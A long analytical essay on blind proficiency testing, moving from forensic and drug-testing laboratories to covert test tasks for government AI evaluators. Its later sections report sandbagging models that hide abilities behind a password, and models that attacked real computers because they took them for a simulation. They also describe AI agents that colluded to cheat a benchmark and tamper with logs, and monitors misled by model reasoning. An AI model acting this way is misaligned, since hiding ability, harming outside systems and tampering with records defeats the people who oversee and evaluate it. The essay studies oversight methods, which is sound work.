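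Firearms examiners have more room for judgement. They compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases and decide whether the same gun fired them. *Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 planted cases up to June 2021, with 558 decisions for which the laboratory knew the right answer. The examiners never matched items from different guns, and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But 40% of their decisions were inconclusive, including 106 of the 143 comparisons of items from different guns (74%).

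Much of the examiners' caution may be justified, because the laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer when the marks are too poor for a firmer one, and it had deliberately planted some difficult items. But an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would also have made no errors. Examiners gave a conclusive answer in only 37 of the 143 comparisons that could have produced a false match.

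Examiners did far worse in an open test in 2023. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) analyses this test, which a commercial provider sent to about 280 examiners. They compared four bullets with a set fired from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One came from a different type of gun, and almost everybody ruled it out. For the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches, 48% were inconclusive and about a third were correct. Excluding the inconclusive answers, 37% were wrong.

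In the clinical studies, laboratories mostly did better on open tests, but here an open test produced many false matches and a blind one produced none. The examiners and bullets differed between the two tests, so the comparison doesn't show that disguising the 2023 test would have improved the results. The difficulty of the items may matter more than whether the examiner recognises the test. But the open format probably did some harm, because some participants assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Real cases can create the same expectation, for instance when a detective asks an examiner to "match these bullets to this gun".

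Disguising the test would not solve most of the other problems Scurich and Albright raise. They object that many test items are too easy, and quote the provider's president admitting that he had been under commercial pressure to make tests easier. One laboratory bought two copies of the 2023 test and found that the bullets in one were well marked while those in the other couldn't support a firm conclusion. The provider also accepted both "different gun" and "inconclusive" as correct. The organiser of a blind test still has to choose how difficult the items should be and which answers to accept.

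Another objection is that a second examiner usually checks the first one's work while knowing the first one's conclusion. In a European study of real cases that Scurich and Albright cite, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know it. In Houston's planted firearms cases, where the second examiner could see the first one's conclusion, the laboratory recorded only one disagreement about a conclusion between 2018 and mid-2021. When it hid the first conclusion in a separate set of 40 checks, examiners disagreed in eight. The two sets contained different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if the usual check is weak, planted cases go through the same weak check as real ones, which makes them a fair test of the laboratory's procedure but a less informative test of the individual examiners.

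### Ending blind samples in workplace drug testing

US transport employers have to test drivers, pilots and other workers for drugs, and from 1990 to January 2018 they also had to send the laboratories blind urine samples attributed to invented donors. This is the longest-running requirement for blind samples that we have a good record of. At first employers sent three blind samples for every 100 real ones. The government cut this to one in 2001, with a maximum of 50 per quarter.

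The Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017) proposed dropping the blind-sample requirement to save employers at least $3.1 million a year, or roughly 50 cents for each of the about 6.3 million drug tests they paid for. The department said it had not identified a laboratory problem with false positives since the 2001 change, and that any discrepancies it had heard about were the fault of the companies that made the blind samples. Inspectors also visited the laboratories twice a year, and the laboratories took an open test every quarter. A worker who disputed a positive result could have a second portion of the sample analysed elsewhere.

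Fifteen of the 25 comments on the proposal were in favour and 10 were against. Opponents, including labour organisations, pointed out that the department had presented no information about false negatives. Some thought laboratories might relax their standards if they no longer had to expect blind samples. Others wanted to keep the samples at least while laboratories were learning to test for four new opioids.

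In its final rule, the Department of Transportation (2017) called the concerns about false negatives and deterrence speculative because nobody had supplied data to support them. It said any false negatives might come from badly made or expired blind samples. It expected laboratories to keep up their standards because they are inspected and their business depends on accuracy.

The department had a good case on false positives. Blind samples had not produced one in more than 25 years, and a worker who gets one has a strong incentive to challenge it. The department's answer on false negatives was much weaker. Nobody appeals against a negative result, so a blind sample is one of the few ways to discover that a laboratory has missed a drug. In the earlier studies of urine testing, laboratories did worse on blind samples mainly because they missed drugs. The long record of accuracy is therefore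 little evidence about the kind of error that blind tests are best at finding. The programme could have produced the data that the department said its critics lacked, because the larger employers had to include drugs in about a fifth of their blind samples.

The change applied only to transport employers. Federal agencies test their own staff under HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs*, and a revised version took effect in February 2024.

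Two international bodies differ in whether they disguise their test samples. The World Anti-Doping Agency sends its accredited laboratories some samples openly and others double-blind, through the organisations that normally collect athletes' samples. A laboratory can lose its accreditation over a false positive. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons selects its designated laboratories through open tests. Laboratories sign up for these tests and must keep doing well in them to stay designated.

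The amount of routine work probably explains much of this difference. Anti-doping laboratories receive a steady stream of numbered samples from athletes whose names they don't know, so a test sample attracts no attention. Designated laboratories rarely receive real samples, and those they do receive may come from a chemical attack, so the organisation might have to fake an international incident to disguise a test as a real sample. It may also lose little by testing openly, because a laboratory would presumably handle a sample from a suspected chemical attack as carefully as any test.

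### Correcting for an imperfect disguise

Most blind tests fall somewhere between a perfect disguise and none. Suppose that a laboratory recognises a share d of the blind samples and handles those as it would handle an open test. The organiser will then see

observed error = d × open error + (1 − d) × routine error

In the blood-lead study, laboratories got 4.5% of the open samples wrong and 17.7% of the blind ones. Suppose that 17.7% is the true error rate in routine work, and that laboratories in another blind test recognise 30% of the samples and handle them like open ones. The observed error rate would be 0.3 × 4.5% + 0.7 × 17.7% = 13.74%, and the gap between open and blind results would shrink by 30%, from 13.2 percentage points to 9.2.

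An organiser that knows d can correct for this by solving for the routine error:

routine error = (observed error − d × open error) ÷ (1 − d)

The answer depends heavily on d when many samples are recognisable. With an open error rate of 4.5% and an observed rate of 13.74%, the formula gives these results.

| Share of blind samples recognised | Routine error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.7% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
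| 30% | 17.7% |
| 50% | 23.0% |
| 70% | 35.3% |

If only 6% of samples are recognised, the share that Houston's analysts reported, the organiser can almost ignore the problem, because a laboratory with a routine error rate of 17.7% would appear to have one of 16.9%. But if the organiser knows only that the recognised share, d, is between 10% and 70%, the routine error rate could be anything from 15% to 35%. Correcting for recognised samples also magnifies chance variation. With 100 blind samples, an observed rate of 13.7% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, and correcting for a d of 30% raises this to 4.9.

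The value of d is hard to measure. Without a reward, an analyst who recognises a test has little reason to say so, especially if she has given it special handling. The organiser could ask her afterwards which samples she thought were tests, but by then she may be guessing with hindsight, and she would learn from the question that there were some.

Guessing can also make analysts look more perceptive than they are. An analyst who suspects half of all her cases will identify about half of the tests by luck, so the organiser also needs to know how often analysts suspect real cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are planted, and analysts suspect half of the planted cases and 5% of the real ones. They will suspect 25 planted cases and about 48 real ones, so about two thirds of their suspicions are wrong. If they take extra care whenever they are suspicious, they will also make fewer errors on those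 48 real cases, which slightly lowers the routine error rate.

It also matters when an analyst recognises the test. The two Houston analysts with matching spectra had already made their measurements when they recognised it, so they could not have taken more care with them. Counting such cases in d would make the correction too large.

Leaving out the samples that analysts say they recognised can make the estimated error rate too high. Careful analysts may be more likely both to notice a test and to get routine work right. If so, the remaining samples come disproportionately from less careful analysts.

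An organiser who doesn't know d can still treat the observed error rate as a minimum for routine work. This assumes that laboratories do better on samples they recognise, and that the laboratory made the errors, rather than a client who wrote down the wrong unit.

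## Whether covert test tasks would work for AI evaluators

A covert test of an AI evaluator would aim to measure how well it performs on an ordinary day, as the planted cases in Houston did for analysts. An organiser could submit a reference model as if it were a new product, or resubmit a previously assessed model under a new name. It could also plant a few items with known answers, such as transcripts to grade, in a genuine assessment. Nobody appears to have tried any of this on a government's evaluator, so most of the evidence comes from open exercises and other fields.

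### A reference model submitted as a real one

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work such a test would take. The researchers, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute, split into two teams. One team trained five models, of which two sandbagged, meaning that they hid part of their ability during an assessment, and three were harmless decoys. The other team played the evaluator and had to tell them apart. It classified one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours, and two after another 80 in which it was allowed to train the models further.

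The evaluators knew they were playing a game. The organiser of a covert test would have to do the same preparation and then hide it.

Anyone preparing a covert test task would first have to make sure that the model's hidden ability is really there, since training can destroy an ability instead of hiding it. Taylor and colleagues checked this with a password. Each sandbagging model did badly unless the prompt contained the password, and the rules required a difference of at least 10 percentage points on one of the tasks. The password couldn't contain hints about the answers. Decoy models had to score within five points of the original model.

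Covert test tasks also have to be the right difficulty. In their first 160 hours, the evaluators missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three decoys as sandbagging. If every institute did that badly, the results wouldn't separate good institutes from poor ones. The models were hard to classify partly because the team that built them was trying to win, for example by giving them distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. The evaluators did better in a practice round with simpler models, although they still missed one.

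Somebody then has to submit the model. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the US evaluator had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. An organiser could invent a start-up, but a busy evaluator might give a start-up's model only a quick look, and the score would then show only how carefully it tests unimportant models. To test how the evaluator handles an important model, the organiser needs a leading developer to submit one under its own name. Ideally the developer would train the hidden ability into a copy of a model it was about to submit anyway, so that the size, style and paperwork would match a genuine submission.

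A covert test requires the developer to deceive an institute it deals with regularly, and the developer's genuine model may have to wait while the institute examines the false one. The developer would also learn which hidden abilities the institute fails to find, which is useful to a company that wants its own models to pass. Once the institute learns of the deception, it has reason to doubt what the developer tells it about the next model, and it relies on such information for its routine work.

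Planting an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks creates a danger, because somebody has to make the model and the evaluator will probably run it without the safeguards of a released product, as is standard in cybersecurity assessments. The organiser can keep the model on the developer's servers, where it is harder to steal, or hide a harmless ability instead, such as arithmetic. But an institute looking for weapons ability may understandably never notice that a model is hiding its arithmetic.

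### An earlier model under a new name

A developer can avoid most of this work by resubmitting an existing model. Nobody has to plant anything in it, so it behaves as real models do, and the test doesn't create a new dangerous model.

However, the "known" answer is only what evaluators found last time. An institute that gets the same result twice is consistent but may have missed the same ability both times. If it gets a higher result the second time, its methods may have improved. The best candidates are therefore models that several institutes have examined thoroughly, but evaluators also know those models best.

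Age is the most obvious clue. A model trained a year ago has no information about the past year's events, and by the standards of late 2026 it would also be weak for a new flagship. The text a model produces can also identify it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method called IRIS that prompts models for random digits or coin flips. Models do this badly, and each departs from randomness in a different way. IRIS trains a classifier on known models' answers, using features such as how often each symbol occurs and how long the runs are, and then compares the unknown model's answers with them. Within one family of models, Qwen3, it distinguished the claimed model from substitutes with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

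Staff would have to suspect something before they ran such a check, and their library would have to include the model. A developer could therefore resubmit an unreleased version that only one other institute has seen, or disguise the model by retraining it slightly. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that classifiers that read only a model's ordinary output miss disguised substitutes, but special probe questions still detect them. Retraining may also change the model's abilities, in which case the earlier result would no longer be the right answer.

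Even without a disguise, the developer has to keep the model unchanged and run it the same way each time. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that offered the same model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to how each company compressed and ran it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that someone who fails to reproduce a result can't tell whether the original claim was wrong, the methods differed or the model had changed under the same name. An organiser would have this problem whenever an institute's two results disagreed.

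### Known items inside a genuine assessment

Airports already plant test items in routine work. Software called threat image projection inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer spots them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at one European airport over four years. About 3% of bags had a planted image. The officers knew about the system but not which bags it would choose.

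Each officer had to see about 100 planted images before the scores could distinguish better officers from worse ones with even modest reliability. By the end of the study, when most officers were scoring high, that number was nearly 190. Officers who did well on planted images also did better when people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. But they caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones, so the score overstated how well they detected real items.

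Some planted images are also easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of them, and about a third contained a visible fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software placed the item among loose things in a tray and 8% when it placed the item in a bag. A planted passage might likewise be easier to hide in a long, messy transcript than in a short one.

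To test an AI evaluator, the organiser could take real transcripts from the model under assessment and change the few key lines, so that a harmless attempt becomes a dangerous one. The evaluator's staff or AI judges would then grade these among thousands of others. This tests less than a false model does, because it covers only grading and can't show whether the evaluator knows how to get a model to show a dangerous ability.

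Planted incidents allow a rough estimate of how many genuine ones the evaluator missed. Suppose it finds 45 of 60 planted incidents, or 75%, and also finds 9 genuine ones. Then there were probably about 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 genuine incidents, and it missed about 3. This works only if the planted incidents are as hard to find as genuine ones. If they are easier, as they were at the airport, the estimate is too low.

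Covert test tasks must also be in the right place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that a review of transcripts had found three cases in which its models broke into real organisations' computers. In September Anthropic explained that this review of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a further set, in which it later found a fourth case. A planted incident would have exposed the gap only if somebody had happened to put it in the overlooked set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases. That is reassuring, but a search designed by staff who already knew about those cases would probably find them.

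The organiser also needs access to the evaluator's internal records and has to remove every planted item before the evaluator reports. Otherwise, the evaluator may blame a real model for something the model never did. An institute could run its own programme, as Houston does, but foreign governments would then have to trust it to report its own failures.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can test laboratories covertly more easily because it also supplies their real samples. It collects dust from nuclear sites on cotton swipes, removes the country and place from the labels, and sends the swipes to laboratories in its member states. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, the agency includes blind quality-control samples among them. No international body distributes transcripts to national AI evaluators for grading, but if one did, it could include as many test transcripts as it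 liked.

### Deterrence and consent

Covert tests might raise an institute's ordinary effort as well as measure it, as Parsons and colleagues hoped they would for laboratories. If an institute examines 15 models a year and can't tell which of them is a test, it has to treat all 15 as it would treat a test, or risk failing. The added effort could be more valuable to other countries than the score.

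There is little evidence that covert test tasks would lead evaluators to do routine work as thoroughly as they do tests. Airport officers did get better at finding planted images over four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. An institute may also be unable to afford the extra work. The evaluator in the earlier example, which made fifty attempts in tests and ten in routine work, would need to make five times as many attempts in routine work.

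Governments might refuse to take part. The nuclear samples show that they will accept hidden tests under an arrangement they have joined, and they would probably accept planted transcripts on the same terms. A false model is more intrusive, because a foreign organiser would be sending software under false pretences to an institute that may also hold classified material. The institute's security staff could reasonably treat that as an attack.

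A covert test could also cause trouble if evaluators believe it is real. An institute that discovers serious weapons ability in what it believes is a new product should warn its ministers, who may warn their allies or order the developer to stop. The organiser therefore needs a senior official in each government who knows about the test and can intervene in time, but that official might reveal the secret.

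### How little a few tasks can show

Suppose the organiser overcomes all this and sends an institute five covert tasks, and the institute passes them all. If it fails each task with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of five passes is (1 − p)⁵, which is still 5% when p is 45%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect record on five tasks can't rule out an evaluator that fails nearly half the time.

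The last two columns of the table borrow the error rates of the blood-lead laboratories on blind samples (17.7%) and open ones (4.5%).

| Covert tasks | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures | Chance of at least one failure if the true rate is 17.7% | Chance of at least one failure if the true rate is 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 62% | 21% |
| 10 | 26% | 86% | 37% |
| 16 | 17% | 96% | 52% |
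| 59 | 5% | over 99.9% | 93% |

An evaluator that fails 17.7% of covert tasks must be given 16 of them to have a 95% chance of failing at least one. Even then, one failure proves little, because an evaluator that fails only 4.5% of covert tasks would also fail at least one of the 16 about half the time.

The British institute has been studying roughly 16 systems a year. If covert tasks made up 5% of its work, which was Houston's target, it would receive fewer than one a year and take about two decades to receive 16. By then the staff, the software and the models would all have changed several times.

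Pooling results across institutes helps a little. If ten institutes take five covert tasks each and none fails, their average failure rate is probably below 6%. But an average of 4.5% could mean that nine institutes never fail and the tenth fails 45% of the time, which would matter to a country that relies on the tenth institute's reports.

Planted transcripts work much better here, since a single large assessment could easily contain 59 of them. But errors cluster. An AI judge that misreads one transcript about stolen money may misread all the others on that topic, so 59 similar transcripts could provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

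### When real work looks like a test

Examiners also learn from covert tests that alarming evidence may be fake. Anthropic's account of September 2026 shows the serious problems this can cause when an AI model is being tested.

In all four incidents, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the model connected to the real internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

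Stronger hints made the model more likely to write that the target might be real but had no significant effect on what it did. Only an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from following its original plan. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

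These models were attacking computers, not assessing other models, so this is indirect evidence about examiners. Anthropic also tried out new AI monitors, whose work is closer to an examiner's because they read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because the models took those targets for part of the exercise, and in September they said they had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

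An institute that knows about covert tests would face the same temptation, and most of the dangers it found would be planted. Suppose one real model in 30 has a hidden danger and the institute evaluates 15 models a year, so it meets a real danger once every two years on average. If the organiser also sends it three covert tests a year, each with a planted danger, it will meet six planted dangers for every real one. An analyst who finds something alarming and thinks "this is probably a test" will be right six times out of seven.

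The organiser could send one covert test a year, which would bring the ratio down to two to one, but then 16 tests would take 16 years. A better safeguard is to require the institute to treat every finding as real until it has filed its report, and only then tell it whether the danger was planted. Likewise, in the airport system, an officer who sees a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the officer has to examine the bag again without it. Even then, officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted item.

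### Competence and honesty

Even a covert scheme that solved every one of these problems couldn't show whether a government will report what its evaluator finds.

Disguising test tasks can't expose a state that lies only about its own models, because the state always knows which models are its own. It can examine every outside model with full effort, report those results truthfully, and lie about one secret model in a military laboratory. The organiser doesn't know that this model exists, so it can't imitate it, and the state wouldn't mistake an imitation for the real model.

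An evaluator that finds 95% of dangers gets the same test score whether its government reports all its findings or conceals those from military models. Other countries learn about 95% of dangers in the first case, but in the second they learn about none of the dangers in military models. A skilled evaluator may even help a dishonest state by telling it exactly what it needs to hide. The one advantage of a good record is that a government whose evaluator has passed many hard tests can't easily claim later that it overlooked an obvious danger.

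Finding a secret model takes other methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying limits on AI research. Those aimed at secret projects include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, inspections and sting operations. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US financial regulator does. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets member states request an inspection of any site at short notice, although none has ever done so.

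For declared projects, Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is going on. This improves on the laboratory director's single signature, since it's harder to keep five people lying than one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses having inspectors repeat some of a developer's logged computations to see whether they produce the recorded results. This could catch a false record, but only for computers the inspectors know about.

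### Fixed budgets and effort logs

An organiser that gives up on deception can still reduce special handling by sending open tests and limiting the effort the evaluator puts into them.

A rule modelled on the American one would require an evaluator to handle a test task the way it handles a real model, with the same staff, tools and number of attempts. Such a rule should be easier to enforce than in laboratories, because AI evaluators do more of their work in software, which can stop when it reaches a limit.

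At the start of each year, the evaluator could declare its budgets, such as ten attempts per question and 150 person-hours for a major new model, and five attempts and 30 hours for a minor update. The organiser would assign each test task to one of these categories, and the evaluator would have to use the same version of its AI examiner, with the same instructions, as it uses for real models in that category. Taylor and colleagues limited hours and methods in a similar way in their game and appointed a referee to enforce the limits. But their evaluators could prepare for as long as they liked before the timed period began. Evaluators could do the same before a proficiency test, so a budget would limit special handling but not teaching to the test.

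A budget also shouldn't stop an institute from following up a worrying sign. The institute could declare what triggers extra work, such as one confirmed success at a dangerous task, and how much extra work follows, provided the same trigger applies to test tasks and real models.

Logs would show whether the institute kept to its budgets. Suppose it examines 15 real models and three test tasks in a year, and each test receives more attempts than any real model. If effort had nothing to do with being a test, this would happen only once in 816 times. There could be an innocent explanation, since the tests may have stood for major models while most of the 15 were minor updates. Comparing the tests with only the major models would be fairer, but the evidence would be weaker. With five major models, for example, the three tests would rank highest by chance once in 56 times. The institute could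 share just the counts, so foreign governments wouldn't need to see anything about a secret model except how much work it received.

Staff who want to hide special handling can do some of the work outside the logged system, and an expert can think harder without spending more hours. AI examiners might also alter the logs. Greenblatt (2026) summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into about 1,200 AI agents that helped each other cheat on a hacking benchmark in July 2026. The agents tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring software would accept their cheats. The software that records an AI examiner's work therefore has to run somewhere the examiner can't change it.

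### Rechecking finished work

Randomly rechecking an evaluator's real work measures its ordinary effort without a fake task, much as New York checked laboratories by re-analysing patients' samples. The evaluator finishes its work and seals the records, and only then learns which part a second team will check. It could seal them by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the records that would no longer match if anyone changed them. Because this involves no deception, it avoids the objection that governments are most likely to raise.

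South Korea uses this method to check hospital laboratories that measure bacteria's resistance to antibiotics. According to *Performance of a quality control center supporting national antimicrobial resistance surveillance* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a central laboratory picks about 5% of each laboratory's routine samples at random, usually every month, and tests them again. It also sends out five known strains every quarter. From 2020 to 2024, every laboratory passed every round on the known strains. All passed the rechecks through 2022, but in 2023 and 2024 the pass rate for rechecks was 96.2%. The two checks have different pass marks, so their pass rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the four major errors in those two years came from data entry or problems with samples, and people would probably avoid some of those slips on a sample they knew was a test.

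Laboratories in Ethiopia did better when their past slides were rechecked than in an open test. In *The Quality of Sputum Smear Microscopy*, Manalebh, Demissie and colleagues (2015) selected 1,123 tuberculosis slides from the log books of 37 laboratories, and a reference laboratory read them again. When the two readings disagreed, a second expert decided without seeing the first expert's result. The laboratories' original readings were right for 99.4% of the slides. In the open test, which used 370 prepared slides, technicians gave a false positive or false negative on 3.5%.

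The difference probably has little to do with effort. About 70% of the test slides were positive, many of them with very few bacteria, compared with 14% of the routine slides. A random sample of routine work contains mostly easy cases, so it measures the average result well but is a poor measure of how the laboratory handles hard cases. The same would be true of an AI evaluator whose transcripts are nearly all harmless. The second team could draw more heavily from the alarming or borderline transcripts, but it would also have to include some of the rest to find dangers that the evaluator had graded as harmless.

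The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban weights its selection in this way. Its stations around the world filter radioactive particles from the air. According to Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues, in *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme*, the organisation typically sends one sample per station to an outside laboratory every quarter. It draws the sample at random from the last 20 with released results, giving priority to those with man-made radioactive substances. In 2023 and 2024 the station and the laboratory agreed on 86.6% of these samples and disagreed on 8.2%, and the rest were questionable. One investigation found that a detector was deteriorating.

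*Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network*, by Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues, reports that besides rechecking, the organisation relies on an open proficiency test every year and a visit to each laboratory every three years. Over the past decade, 95% of the test results have been passes, yet a visit usually reveals 10 to 20 things to correct.

For AI evaluators, rechecking works best on graded transcripts. If an evaluator has graded 2,000 transcripts and the second team regrades 5% of them, it regrades 100. If the evaluator gets 5% of its grades wrong, there is a more than 99% chance that those 100 include at least one error. Whole assessments are harder to recheck because there are so few. If the second team repeats one in five, the institute with 15 models a year will have three assessments checked, and any particular bad assessment has an 80% chance of not being among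 them.

Regrading can't reveal an ability that the first team never drew out, because no transcript shows it. To check for that, the second team has to examine the model itself. Somebody must have kept the exact version the first team used, and the second team needs access to it and perhaps to the evaluator's secret test material. This brings back some of the repetition that proficiency testing was supposed to avoid, but only for one model in five.

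It also brings back the problem of secrecy. A government that won't show its secret models to foreigners is unlikely to accept a one in five chance of having to, and a second team from its own country would do little to convince anyone else. The test-ban organisation lets a state that hosts a station exclude up to 25% of the certified laboratories from receiving its samples. In a network of ten AI evaluators, an equivalent rule would let each country exclude two of the other nine.
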